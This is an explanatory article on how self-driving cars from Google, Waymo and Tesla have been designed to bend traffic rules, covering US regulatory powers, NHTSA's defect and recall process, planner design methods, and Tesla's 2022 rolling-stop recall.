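# When self-driving cars break traffic rules the way people do, and how regulators respond

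## Who sets and enforces the rules for cars that drive themselves

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. It drives under traffic laws that legislators wrote for people, who often roll through stop signs, drive a little over the limit and edge into crosswalks, mostly without getting a ticket. Since Google began its self-driving project in 2009, developers have had to decide whether their software may do the same. The main US developers have been Google; Waymo, which grew out of Google's project; the carmaker Tesla; and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. Federal agencies, state agencies and police each have some power to respond when a car breaks the rules, and which of them can act depends first on how much of the driving the software does.

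### Who counts as the driver

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0, where the software at most warns the driver or brakes in an emergency, to Level 5, where it could drive anywhere. Nearly all the trouble over traffic law has come from Levels 2 and 4.

At Level 2, usually called driver assistance, the software steers and controls speed at the same time, while a person watches the road and steps in when necessary. In its chart of the levels, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, calls the Level 2 driver "fully responsible" for driving. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, and Tesla classes it as one.

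At Level 4 the software does all of the driving within a limited area. NHTSA describes this to consumers as "System drives, you ride." Such a vehicle is a driverless car, and a robotaxi if its passengers pay. *Levels of Automation* (2023), from San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA), describes the Waymo, Cruise and Zoox cars on the city's streets as ones that "strive for" Level 4, which stops short of saying they had reached it.

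The level of automation determines who is responsible for a violation. When NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving in October 2025, it wrote in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that a Level 2 driver stays responsible at all times, "including complying with applicable traffic laws". So if a Tesla runs a red light with the software on, the ticket goes to the person behind the wheel. A robotaxi has no one behind the wheel, and its passenger is no more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi, so responsibility falls to the company. California police have been able to send a company a notice of noncompliance, a document alleging a traffic violation, only since 1 July 2026.

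Holding the driver responsible does not clear the manufacturer, though. NHTSA has warned since 2016 that a system may be unsafe if it does not account for foreseeable driver distraction. The agency therefore centred its Tesla investigation on whether the software sometimes makes an illegal move so unexpectedly that even a supervising driver has no time to stop it.

### Three powers

The federal government and the states divided responsibility for regulating cars before self-driving cars existed. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, guidance that NHTSA issued in 2017, describes this division. NHTSA writes safety standards for new vehicles and manages recalls, while states license drivers, register vehicles, make and enforce traffic law, and regulate insurance and liability. The agency also urged states to leave regulation of the design and performance of automated systems to the federal government.

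Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but none yet covers how a car should drive. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, described plans to fill this gap in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated cars, devise tests for them, and finish before the end of President Trump's current term. Until then, it can regulate driving behaviour mainly through its power to act against defects.

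States decide whether a driverless car may operate at all. Some require testing and permits, while others forbid vehicles to run without a driver, according to a lawyer quoted in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. Washington, DC, still required a driver in the summer of 2026, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. California, which revised its permit rules that April, can restrict, suspend or revoke an operating permit, which is a far greater threat than any fine to a company with thousands of cars in the state.

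Congress could change this division of authority. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would override state and local bans on driverless passenger cars, but the Eno Center for Transportation thought it unlikely to pass in the current session. Even supporters of federal control have wanted states and localities to keep enforcing traffic safety laws against automated cars. In 2017, Senators Gary Peters and Bill Nelson backed an earlier Senate bill but asked for clear wording to protect that power, according to the Eno Center's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*.

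Police enforce traffic rules one violation at a time, with penalties that legislators designed for people, including jail, which cannot be applied to software. In a July 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA reminded developers that human drivers who get in the way of emergency crews face fines and even jail.

### Why breaking a traffic law is not in itself a defect

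Running a stop sign breaks state law, but it does not automatically give NHTSA a case, because the test Congress set for the agency is whether the vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA (2016) explained how it applies both parts of that test to automated driving in an enforcement bulletin, which has no legal force itself but relies on court decisions that do.

The first half is fairly easy to meet. A vehicle has a defect if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation", and courts have taken "significant" to mean little more than "not trivial". NHTSA counts software, including later updates, as vehicle equipment. It does not have to find the engineering cause of a failure, but if it knows the cause, it can treat the software as defective before any failure happens on the road.

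To meet the second half, NHTSA must expect the defect to contribute to a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. If the hazard is grave enough, an "exceedingly small" number suffices, and the agency does not have to wait for the first injury.

Traffic law only partly overlaps with this test. NHTSA gives the example of a gear selector so unclear that a driver may get out believing the car is in park. That could well be an unreasonable risk, though it violates no traffic law. Conversely, a car going three miles an hour over the limit on an empty road is breaking the law, but the agency would probably struggle to show enough danger to justify a recall. Tesla's rolling-stop feature was illegal in almost every state, but Tesla recalled it in 2022 because it increased the risk of collision.

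### From complaint to recall

Most cases begin with complaints, which anyone may file. NHTSA received 75,267 of them in 2019, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* states that no set number of complaints triggers an investigation. Manufacturers must also give the agency their records of deaths, injuries and warranty claims. Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars or driver assistance. Before that, NHTSA learned of these crashes haphazardly, from the news, police or companies that chose to call, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

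Staff then rank each problem by how badly it could hurt someone, how often it happens, and whether a driver would notice it coming. In NHTSA's sample grid, a hazard that could kill and gives no warning is rated red starting at the second-lowest of five frequency levels. A hazard that causes only minor injuries is rated no higher than yellow, however common it is. Habitual lawbreaking that rarely hurts anybody would rank low on a grid like that.

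If the evidence holds up, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, publishes a summary of the problem and sends the manufacturer questions. It aims to finish this stage within eight months. If it needs more testing, it moves to an engineering analysis, which it aims to finish within 18 months. During this stage, investigators may inspect vehicles and question rival manufacturers for comparison. If they find a safety defect and the company still has not acted, the agency can request a recall by letter. After that it can order one, and the Justice Department can go to court.

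The agency seldom has to go that far. In 2019 it oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations, because manufacturers often agreed to a recall in earlier discussions or had found the defect themselves. A company that knows of a safety defect, or should know, has five working days to file a report describing the fault, the vehicles and the remedy. It then has 60 days to notify owners. When the defect is in software, the company usually fixes it with an over-the-air update, so the car doesn't have to go to a garage.

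### The law as written and the law as enforced

Setting and enforcing rules for self-driving cars is awkward because people don't obey traffic law to the letter, and police don't expect them to. Most streets in New York City have a speed limit of 25 mph, but the city's speed cameras trigger a ticket only for vehicles going more than 10 mph over the limit. A driver who passes one at 34 mph has broken the law but won't get a ticket. Regular drivers learn this margin and use it. An engineer setting a self-driving car's top speed for such a street therefore has to choose between the posted limit and the higher speed at which the cameras trigger tickets.

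Federal vehicle law has long covered drivers who break traffic rules. In a 1975 case against General Motors, which NHTSA cites, an appeals court found that the law's protection was not limited to "careful drivers who fastidiously observed speed limits". In its 2017 guidance, NHTSA wanted developers of automated cars to account for all governing traffic laws, but it also expected the cars to handle situations in which people break a law for safety, such as crossing a double line to get around a broken-down vehicle. Speeding to match other traffic, such as driving 34 mph in a 25 mph zone, is harder to defend because it is not a necessity.

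People who want automated cars to drive as humans do argue that this is safer and keeps traffic moving. Other road users expect cars to behave as drivers normally do, so a car that holds exactly 25 while the street moves at 33 attracts tailgaters and invites risky overtaking. A car that will never cross a double line can block a street behind a single stalled truck. Opponents argue that legislators make the rules and police decide when to overlook violations, and that a company has the authority to do neither. They add that a speeding driver makes one choice on one road and risks losing a licence, whereas a company makes the choice once for its whole fleet, which drives among pedestrians and cyclists who had no say in it.

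Crash data could in principle support or refute the safety argument, which looks stronger for crossing a double line than for rolling through a stop sign, where a full stop adds only a second or two. The argument from authority would hold even if every rolling stop proved harmless, so no data could refute it. NHTSA can do little with that argument because its test is about risk, so legislatures, permit offices and police must take it up.

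### Four degrees of intent

How people judge an illegal manoeuvre depends a good deal on whether the company intended it. There are four degrees of intent to distinguish.

A *written exception* is a software rule that makes the car break traffic law under stated conditions. Engineers specify the rule and someone approves it. The main example is Tesla's rolling stop, and Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for it.

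With a *user setting*, the company builds the illegal behaviour and the customer switches it on. A feature can be both a written exception and a user setting. The rolling stop was both, because the first of its seven conditions was that the feature be enabled in the car's settings.

Developers train self-driving software on recordings of human driving, and it reproduces what people do, lawful or not. Developers don't deliberately design these *learned habits*. Any intent comes later, when they notice a habit and leave it in place.

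In a *plain failure*, the company meant the car to follow the rule but the car didn't, for example because the software mistook a red light for green or missed a sign.

All four can look identical to a bystander, and documents are the best way to tell them apart. Written exceptions and user settings are often documented publicly, in recall reports, release notes or the menu on the car's screen. Without documents, the pattern of behaviour offers hints. A written exception tends to have exact limits, such as a speed the car never exceeds while rolling through a stop sign, and it appears or vanishes across the fleet with a new software version. A learned habit should have less exact limits and vary with the traffic, as human driving does. Failures often cluster in places where something causes the software to make mistakes. Several Teslas entered one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, against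 a red light, and NHTSA understood that Tesla later took action to fix the problem there. A cluster like that suggests a problem with how the software handles that intersection, more than a general tendency to run red lights.

NHTSA can demand company files, which hold stronger evidence. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla about Full Self-Driving, asked for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with what the software detected, what it planned to do and what it showed the driver. If the log shows that the software mistook a red light for green, the violation was a plain failure. If the software detected the red light correctly and planned to go anyway, the violation could be either a failure or a learned habit. Other material that NHTSA requested may help settle which it was, including test results and every related design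 change with the reason for it. A company that saw the behaviour in testing and released the software anyway has left a learned habit in place, while one that first heard of it from a customer has, at least until its next release, a better claim that it was a plain failure.

Tesla faced fines of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum total of about $139 million, if it did not answer fully. It could also ask the agency to keep business information confidential, in which case the public would get a copy of its answers with that information blacked out.

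## Google's early cars and the ways software can bend a rule

Almost as soon as its self-driving project began, Google found that ordinary driving differs from written traffic law. In a 2009 test, one of its cars could not get through a four-way stop, where every driver must halt and the first to arrive goes first. The software waited for the other cars to stop completely, but their drivers kept edging forward to claim the next turn, so the Google car stayed where it was. The New York Times reported this in 2015, in an article that also ran as Rear View Safety's *Google's Driverless Cars Run Into Problem*.

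The engineers got the car moving by having it edge forward as well, decisively enough when its turn came that nobody tried to cross first. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team fixing faults found in road tests, explained the change to the San Jose Mercury News (Johnson, *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, 2014). He called this assertive rather than aggressive, and thought that if a car always yielded, "everybody will just stomp on you all day". On freeways, the cars also left a shorter gap to the vehicle ahead than some driver-training manuals recommend, because other drivers were tempted to dart into a longer one.

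Inching forward after a full stop is legal, and that seems to be what the cars did. Electronic Design's *Google is trying to teach its self-driving cars to cut corners* describes a "creep" function that a car could use after stopping at an intersection. Fortune (2015), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said Google had "previously" programmed its cars to make complete stops and never cross a double yellow line, which could mean that they had begun to roll through stop signs. Fairfield's account makes that unlikely, as does *Look, no hands! Test driving a Google car* (Ingrassia, 2014), in which a reporter who rode in one of the cars in August 2014 saw it stop at stop signs.

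### Ten over the limit

The same ride produced a clearer case of intended lawbreaking. Dmitri Dolgov, the project's lead software engineer, told Ingrassia that keeping to the speed limit could be dangerous when other cars were going much faster. Google had therefore programmed its car to go up to 10 mph over the limit "when traffic conditions warrant". Dolgov did not say how much faster the other cars had to be going. The car did not speed on the 25-minute ride, so the evidence is Dolgov's word, but that is good evidence because he led the software work and was describing a deliberate choice, on the record, to a reporter. This allowance was a written exception in the sense of the previous section.

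When the BBC asked about the allowance, a spokesman for Britain's transport department said speed limits "will still apply to driverless cars" (*Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the testing of self-driving cars, had adopted its first rules that May. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) printed them in full. A company could test only with a trained driver in the seat, and that driver had to obey "all provisions of the Vehicle Code", without exception, whether or not the software was driving. The rule took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the California Code of Regulations, four weeks after Ingrassia's article. From then on, a test driver who let the software hold 75 mph in a 65 mph zone would have broken the testing rules as well as the speed limit.

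No report from the time mentions any action by the DMV over the allowance. That November its deputy director, Bernard Soriano, confirmed to the Mercury News that Google's cars had received no tickets and caused no accidents, and said "we're pleased" by the safety record. His remark was about crashes and tickets, so it is weak evidence that the department approved of speeding, but it does suggest that the department was judging the project by its results.

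Four years later the DMV wrote an exception into the rule. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), one commenter on the draft proposed letting test drivers depart from traffic law when the safety of the car's occupants or other road users made it necessary, and the department adopted the wording. Another thought that some departures were legitimate and urged the department to approve them case by case. The department instead let companies make that judgement themselves, in advance, in their software. A company applying to put its cars into general use had to certify that the technology was designed to obey the law except when breaking it was "necessary to enhance the safety" of the people in the car or around it. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the 2026 version of the testing rules, keeps the exception for test drivers and extends it to the safety of "others,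 including vulnerable road users", a group that includes pedestrians and cyclists.

### Eleven under

On 12 November 2015 a police officer in Mountain View, Google's home town, saw traffic backing up behind one of the company's small two-seat prototypes, which was going 24 mph on a street with a 35 mph limit. The officer pulled it over, spoke to the people inside about how it chose its speed, and let it go without a ticket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A first for Google’s self-driving car* (2015). Police said any ticket would have gone to the human in the car. Google posted a photograph of the stop and joked, "Bet humans don't get pulled over for that too often," according to *Cop stops Google driverless car for moving slow* (2015).

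California law forbids driving so slowly that it blocks the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless safety or another law requires the low speed. A car can therefore break the law while staying well under the posted limit. People have often used this story to argue that a self-driving car that follows the rules to the letter is a nuisance, and that Google was right to loosen them.

The police stop of Google's prototype is evidence against driving 11 mph under the limit, but it has no bearing on driving 10 mph over it. The prototype was slow because Google had capped it at 25 mph, which the company said was meant to make the cars feel "friendly and approachable". Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the project, gave another reason: the cap let the prototypes count as neighbourhood electric vehicles, a class close to golf carts. These vehicles can legally lack air bags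 and some other equipment required in ordinary cars, but they may not use roads with limits above 35 mph. Both explanations may be true. A car without the cap could have satisfied the officer by driving at the legal limit of 35 mph.

Google had somewhat better evidence that its cars were too timid. Fortune reported that human drivers had rear-ended the cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents by September 2015. Chris Urmson, who led the project, called the cars "a little more cautious than they need to be". They tapped the brakes often, which can surprise a driver following closely. Electronic Design noted that their rate of rear-end crashes was above the national average, but that national figures may omit bumps as slight as those Google reported. Even taken at face value, the figures are a stronger reason to make the cars brake more smoothly than to make them drive faster.

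In early 2016 Google's engineers taught the cars another human habit, keeping close to the kerb before a right turn. On El Camino Real, a wide boulevard through Mountain View, the right-hand lane often has room for two lines of traffic, and drivers about to turn right move over so that others can pass. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), originally one of Google's monthly reports, presents this as respect for "the spirit of the road" as well as the letter of the traffic code. California's code also tells drivers to turn right from as close to the kerb as practicable. On 14 February a car that had moved over met sandbags around a storm drain. It stopped, let some vehicles go by, then angled back toward the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the side of a bus passing at 15 mph. The software had detected the bus but wrongly predicted that it would give way, because the car was ahead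 of it. The test driver had expected the same. Google accepted "some responsibility" and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

### Is it safer to keep up with traffic?

Dolgov defended speeding on the grounds that matching the traffic lowers a car's crash risk. If he is right, driving 10 mph over the limit might count as necessary for safety under California's later wording, but otherwise it is ordinary speeding.

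The claim has a long history. In 1964 David Solomon, a researcher at the US Bureau of Public Roads, published a study of 10,000 drivers in crashes on 600 miles of rural highway. He compared the speeds of the crashed vehicles with the average speed of traffic on the same roads. Crash rates followed a U-shaped curve, lowest near the average speed and higher on both sides of it, according to a federal review quoted in CAzBike's *Brush up on the Solomon Curve*. On a simple reading, the curve means that a slow car is dangerous because its speed differs from that of the traffic around it, and that it should speed up.

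The slow side of the curve has not held up well. Solomon relied on estimates, made after the crashes, of how fast the vehicles had been going. Many of the slow ones were turning or had just pulled out of a side road. A car waiting to turn left across traffic is at risk because of the turn, and going faster can't remove that risk. According to the Federal Highway Administration's 1998 review, turning vehicles accounted for 44 percent of all crashes in studies by the Research Triangle Institute, which West and Dunn reported in 1971. When researchers excluded those vehicles, the extra risk of driving much slower than average was far less pronounced. Vehicles more than two standard deviations above the average speed, which on a typical road means the fastest two or three in a hundred, had the greatest risk.

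Solomon's figures also look different when crash severity is considered. Kitsap Daily News' *Should I keep up with flow of traffic* points out that drivers who crashed at the highest speeds died at 22 times the rate of those who crashed at the lowest. It also quotes later studies that found "no evidence" of extra risk for slower vehicles. In the best known work of this kind, from 1997, Craig Kloeden and colleagues at the University of Adelaide compared cars in injury crashes with cars that passed the same spots at the same time of day. On streets with a limit of 60 km/h, the risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit, and slower cars had no measurable extra risk. If that pattern held exactly, driving 10 mph over the limit on such a street would raise the risk around tenfold. The team had to reconstruct the speeds of the crashed cars, so the direction of the effect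 is more reliable than its exact size.

Another version of the argument concerns whole roads. In 1985 the economist Charles Lave compared highway death rates across US states and concluded that they depended more on the variation in speeds than on the average speed. The engineer Gary Davis argued in 2002 that a road with more varied speeds can have more crashes even if slow drivers are the safest people on it. Lave's finding therefore doesn't necessarily support keeping pace with everyone else. Suppose that each driver's risk is proportional to the square of their speed. On one road everybody drives at 60 mph, and the average risk is 3,600 units. On another, half drive at 50 and half at 70, and the average is (2,500 + 4,900) / 2, or 3,700. The second road is more dangerous because of the drivers at 70. If the ones at 50 sped up to match them, the average would rise to 4,900.

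This evidence doesn't quite settle the case Dolgov had in mind, a road where nearly everybody else is already speeding, because the Adelaide team measured cars' speeds without isolating that situation. The worry about tailgaters and risky overtaking is plausible for a car doing 55 mph on a freeway where the traffic is doing 70. The argument for speeding with traffic weakens quickly on smaller streets. Crash energy grows with the square of speed, so going from 65 to 75 mph adds about a third, while going from 25 to 35 nearly doubles it, and the people most exposed on a 25 mph street are on foot. The argument also depends on self-driving cars being rare. If every third car on a two-lane road kept to the limit, traffic would move at roughly the limit.

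As a safety measure, Google's allowance was defensible on a fast freeway but hard to defend on a residential street. Where a car applies such an allowance depends on how its engineers write the rule.

### Limits, thresholds and penalties

Several times a second, a self-driving car's planning software generates possible paths for the next few seconds, predicts what everyone nearby will do, and chooses a path. Engineers can build a traffic rule into this process in different ways, and the way they choose largely determines how the car behaves when the rule is inconvenient.

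With a *fixed constraint*, the software discards any path that breaks the rule before it compares the rest. The prototype's 25 mph cap worked this way in effect, since it stayed the same however much traffic built up behind the car. Constraints are easy to test and to explain to a regulator, but the four-way stop in 2009 showed a weakness. A car that may proceed only once all the others have stopped will keep waiting as long as any of them keeps moving. If every path breaks some constraint, the planner has no path to choose, and the car must stop or ask for help.

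An *adjustable threshold* keeps the constraint but changes its value. Google's speed rule can be written as a cap equal to the speed limit plus a margin, which is normally zero but can rise to 10 mph in fast traffic. The shorter following gap on freeways was also an adjustable threshold, as was Tesla's rolling stop, with its seven conditions. Engineers have to decide when the threshold changes and by how much, and someone can later read what they decided. Whether the rule is sensible depends on those conditions, since a 10 mph margin on every road would be much worse than one confined to freeways.

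The third method is a *weighted penalty*. The software scores every path, including illegal ones, by adding up crash risk, delay, discomfort and lawbreaking, each multiplied by a weight. It chooses the path with the lowest total.

In an invented example, a stopped van blocks the lane of a narrow street. A self-driving car can get past only by crossing a line that the law forbids drivers to cross, even to get around an obstruction. The software gives waiting behind the van a penalty of 120 points. It gives crossing the line a penalty of 25 points for risk and delay, plus a legal penalty that the engineers have chosen.

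If the penalty is 50, crossing scores 75 in total, below the 120 for waiting, so the car crosses. If the penalty is 200, crossing scores 225 and the car waits. The behaviour changes at a penalty of 95, where the two scores are equal. Intent is harder to establish here than with a threshold, because no line of the code contains an instruction to cross and the engineer who chose 50 may have been thinking of a different street. An investigator who had the weights could still calculate when the car would break the law, and could ask whether anyone at the company had done the same.

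A weighted penalty lets the car respond to circumstances nobody listed. Suppose a cyclist comes the other way, raising the risk and delay of crossing from 25 points to 90. With the penalty of 50, the total is now 140, and the car waits until the cyclist has gone by. The drawback is that other factors can outweigh any finite penalty. If the score for waiting rises by two points a second, even the car with the penalty of 200 will cross the line after a little under a minute more, although its engineer may have wanted it never to cross.

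### Ranked rules

One way to stop a car from breaking an important rule for the sake of lesser goals is to rank its rules in order of priority. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues, working with the self-driving company nuTonomy, described such a scheme, which they called rulebooks. Each rule measures how badly a path violates it, such as how far the car strays over a line. To compare two paths, the software finds the most important rule on which they differ and prefers the path that violates it less, however the paths compare on lower-ranked rules. Engineers can leave some pairs of rules unranked until they have a reason to rank them. This lets a company start from a common core and add what local law or custom requires.

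If the ban on crossing the line ranks above delay, the car behind the van waits however long the van stays. The planner chooses the path that obeys the ban without considering the 120 points. A fixed constraint would produce the same wait, but the two methods differ when every path breaks a rule. If a child runs out and the car can avoid the child only by swerving over the line, a planner with a fixed ban on crossing has no acceptable path. A planner with ranked rules crosses the line, provided its engineers have ranked avoiding people above staying in lane.

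Ranking is blunt in its own way, because it can't account for degree. If avoiding delay ranked above not crossing the line, the car would cross to save one second, as long as no higher rule prevented it. Engineers can soften this by adding a rule between the two, for example that the car should not stay behind a stationary vehicle for more than a minute. The car then waits for a minute and crosses. This builds lawbreaking back into the software, but as a written rule that a regulator can read and object to, whereas a weighted penalty would have hidden it in a number.

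### Learning from people, and checking the result

*Imitation learning*, the source of the learned habits described in the previous section, uses no written rules, at least at first. Engineers train a neural network to predict what the drivers in their recordings did next, adjusting it until its predictions come close. The car then does what the network predicts a person would do. If most drivers in the recordings slow to walking pace at a stop sign without halting, the car tends to do the same. Behind the van, it would probably wait about as long as they did and then cross.

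When a network learns by imitating recorded drivers, no one sets a number, such as 10 mph or a penalty of 50, that others can ask about, but the company still chooses the recordings. It can remove recordings of drivers who roll through stop signs, train the network further with a penalty for doing so, or add a fixed constraint that rejects any illegal path the network proposes. Each remedy brings back some of the explicit choices that imitation had avoided, and may lose some of the natural driving that made imitation attractive.

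Whichever method the engineers use, someone has to specify exactly what the law requires, and traffic codes are full of vague words like "reasonable" and "safe". In 2020 Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich translated rules for German motorways into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always be true, and in what order or within what time events must happen. A rule for stop signs might require that whenever the car crosses the stop line, its speed has been zero at some point since it reached the sign. A car that rolls through at 2 mph without stopping breaks this rule, even if it carefully checked for traffic in both directions.

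Vaguer rules, such as the duty to keep a safe distance, take more work to formalise. The team had to define the distance in terms of both cars' speeds and how hard they can brake. They also had to allow a short grace period after another driver cuts in, since a car can't restore the gap instantly. Deciding how many seconds to allow is a legal judgement as much as a technical one. Google's engineers shortened the gap on freeways to try to prevent such cut-ins.

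Whether a car obeys a formula of this kind depends on how engineers use it. They can treat it as a constraint, penalize violations or rank it against other rules. They can also check recorded drives against it, including those of a car trained by imitation, whose network contains no stop-sign rule to inspect.

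## Tesla's rolling stops and the 2022 recall

On 20 October 2020 Tesla released software that let some of its cars pass a stop sign without stopping. The cars belonged to a small group of customers trying Full Self-Driving Beta, the test version of Tesla's driver assistance for city streets. The software allowed the cars to break traffic law under specific conditions, which Tesla had to describe exactly to NHTSA when it recalled the feature fifteen months later.

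According to Tesla's recall report, a car would roll through only if all seven of these conditions held:

- The owner had enabled the feature in the car's FSD Beta profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop, an intersection where traffic from every direction faces a stop sign.
- The car was going slower than 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
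- The software detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
- The car had sufficient visibility on its approach.
- Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The 5.6 mph figure equals 9 km/h, or 2.5 metres per second, so Tesla's engineers probably chose it in metric units.

Tesla introduced the profiles in the first condition in October 2021, a year after the feature itself. Owners could choose Chill, Average or Assertive, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Beta* (2021) described the choice as one of the biggest changes in that update. The three profiles were forerunners of the later "Mad Max" profile. According to the descriptions shown to owners, which Deccan Herald reproduced, an Assertive car would follow other vehicles more closely, change lanes more often to gain speed and stay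 in passing lanes, and it "may perform rolling stops". The description of Average included the same words about rolling stops, although many accounts treated the behaviour as peculiar to Assertive.

Those descriptions did not mention stop signs. Streetsblog California (2022) reported that some Tesla fans thought the company meant "optional stops", such as the pause before pulling out of a driveway. The recall report showed that the feature did apply to stop signs. An owner could easily have made the same mistake, and any ticket would have gone to the owner rather than to Tesla.

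### What a rolling stop saves

Suppose a car reaches the stop line at 2.5 metres per second and brakes and accelerates at a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared. It takes about 1.7 seconds to stop and another 1.7 to regain its speed, covering about 4.2 metres in total. A car that holds 2.5 metres per second covers the same distance in 1.7 seconds, so rolling saves about 1.7 seconds plus however long the stopping car stands still. With a one-second pause, an owner who passes ten such signs a day saves 27 seconds.

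At this speed, the car's stopping distance depends mostly on reaction time. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in 0.45 metres. If the software takes half a second to react, the car travels another 1.25 metres, for a total of 1.7. If the software misses the hazard and the supervising driver takes a second and a half to react, the total is about 4.2 metres, more than the width of a traffic lane.

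The risk therefore depends mainly on what the software fails to detect. The conditions for a rolling stop require that it has detected no pedestrians, so the car could still roll when a child is hidden behind a parked van. The condition on other cars mentions only moving ones, so, read literally, it would let a Tesla roll while another driver was stopped at the next sign, about to go. The 30 mph limit refers to the posted limits on the surrounding roads, so it does little to rule out a driver doing 45.

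The restriction to all-way stops probably did the most for safety. At a two-way stop, traffic on the main road doesn't have to stop and may be going 50 mph. But the restriction helps only if the software classifies the intersection correctly and drivers on the other roads obey their stop signs, which the Tesla itself was not doing. People misclassify intersections too. *Analysis of Rural Intersection Accidents Caused by Stop Sign Violation* (Stokes, Rys and colleagues, 2000) summarises research on places where drivers may mistake a two-way stop for a four-way one.

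One safety advantage of rolling is that the car is exposed to cross traffic for less time. A 5-metre car crossing a 10-metre intersection takes about 4.5 seconds to clear it if it accelerates from a standstill at the edge, and about 3.1 seconds if it enters at 2.5 metres per second. But the rolling car's software and driver also have less time to look before it enters.

### Defective, or merely illegal?

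By January 2022 Tesla had expanded the test from a few thousand cars to nearly 60,000, and the Assertive profile was attracting attention. Axios' *Your Tesla could drive like a jerk* (2022) said the new software let owners choose how aggressively their cars drove, "even to the point of bending rules". Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January to discuss the rolling-stop feature, and on 20 January it decided to recall 53,822 cars in the United States. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, it also recalled cars in Canada and promised that later releases would not contain the feature. Owners only had to install an update, which became available in early February.

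Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in a tweet quoted by Claims Journal that "there were no safety issues" and that the car "simply slowed to ~2 mph" when the view was clear and nobody was around. This is consistent with the recall report if 2 mph was typical and 5.6 mph the maximum. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is almost eight times as long at 5.6 mph as at 2 mph. The feature was much safer at 2 mph, but it also saved only about 0.6 seconds plus the time the car would have spent stopped.

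Musk's better evidence was that Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or warranty claims related to the feature. But most of the cars had been in the test for less than four months, and crashes at any one intersection are rare. By a statistical rule of thumb, something that has not happened in *n* independent trials could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/*n*. Suppose, generously, that 50,000 cars each rolled through two stop signs a day for 100 days. With no crashes in those 10 million rolls, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10 million, or about 11 crashes a year for the same cars. The clean record therefore doesn't rule out the "non-negligible" number of future crashes that NHTSA looks for.

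It also does not show that such crashes were likely, and NHTSA published little to suggest that they were. The agency's letter acknowledging the recall, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), describes the danger in one sentence: "Failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash." The letter contains no test results and no estimate of how much the risk might increase.

The agency did not have to produce either, because Tesla conceded the point. Tesla's chronology of events lists two meetings and no formal investigation. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla wrote that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists". Tesla had reason not to fight, since the remedy was a software update and NHTSA already had two larger investigations open, one into Autopilot crashes with emergency vehicles and one into games that passengers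 could play on the car's screen.

In NHTSA's view, software can be defective even when it works exactly as its designers intended. The agency told reporters that the defects federal law forbids include "intentional design choices that are unsafe". That covers exceptions to traffic rules that designers write into the software, but NHTSA still has to show that a given exception is unsafe.

Neither the recall report nor NHTSA's letter mentions state traffic law, but the illegality of rolling stops was probably a major reason for the recall. If Tesla had programmed its cars to creep at 5 mph through intersections with yield signs instead of stop signs, under the same conditions, it is hard to imagine a recall, even though the cars would have moved in the same way. The sign does affect safety somewhat, since a pedestrian who knows that cars must stop may step out sooner in front of one that is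 still rolling. But nobody measured that effect, and the case for the recall rested on a plausible risk that Tesla had created deliberately and could remove at almost no cost.

### How often people stop

In decades of studies, the share of drivers who stopped fully at stop signs has ranged from 1 percent to 85 percent, and much of the spread comes from where researchers looked. A 1986 study by Zaidel and colleagues, summarised by Stokes and colleagues, found that full stops rose from 79 percent to 85 percent after road crews painted warning stripes on the approach. John Trinkaus watched four residential T-junctions over 17 years and saw full stops fall from about 37 percent to 1 percent. Local authorities had put up those signs mainly to slow traffic, according to *Stop Sign Compliance*, a round-up on an Arizona cycling-law site. It also includes a 1997 count from Georgia, in which 7.4 percent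 of drivers stopped completely at all-way stops, the kind of intersection where Teslas rolled.

Whether drivers stop fully depends heavily on other traffic. In California in 1968, Johannes Feest found that only about 15 percent of drivers stopped fully when there was no cross traffic. In Canada, Stuart McKelvie found that most drivers stopped when another vehicle was near but only slowed when the road seemed clear. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), a study of drivers with type 1 diabetes, used data from sensors and cameras in cars and excluded approaches where other traffic had affected the driver. It counted full stops in 1,140 of 3,004 approaches, or 38 percent, but required a full stop to last two seconds, which is stricter than the law.

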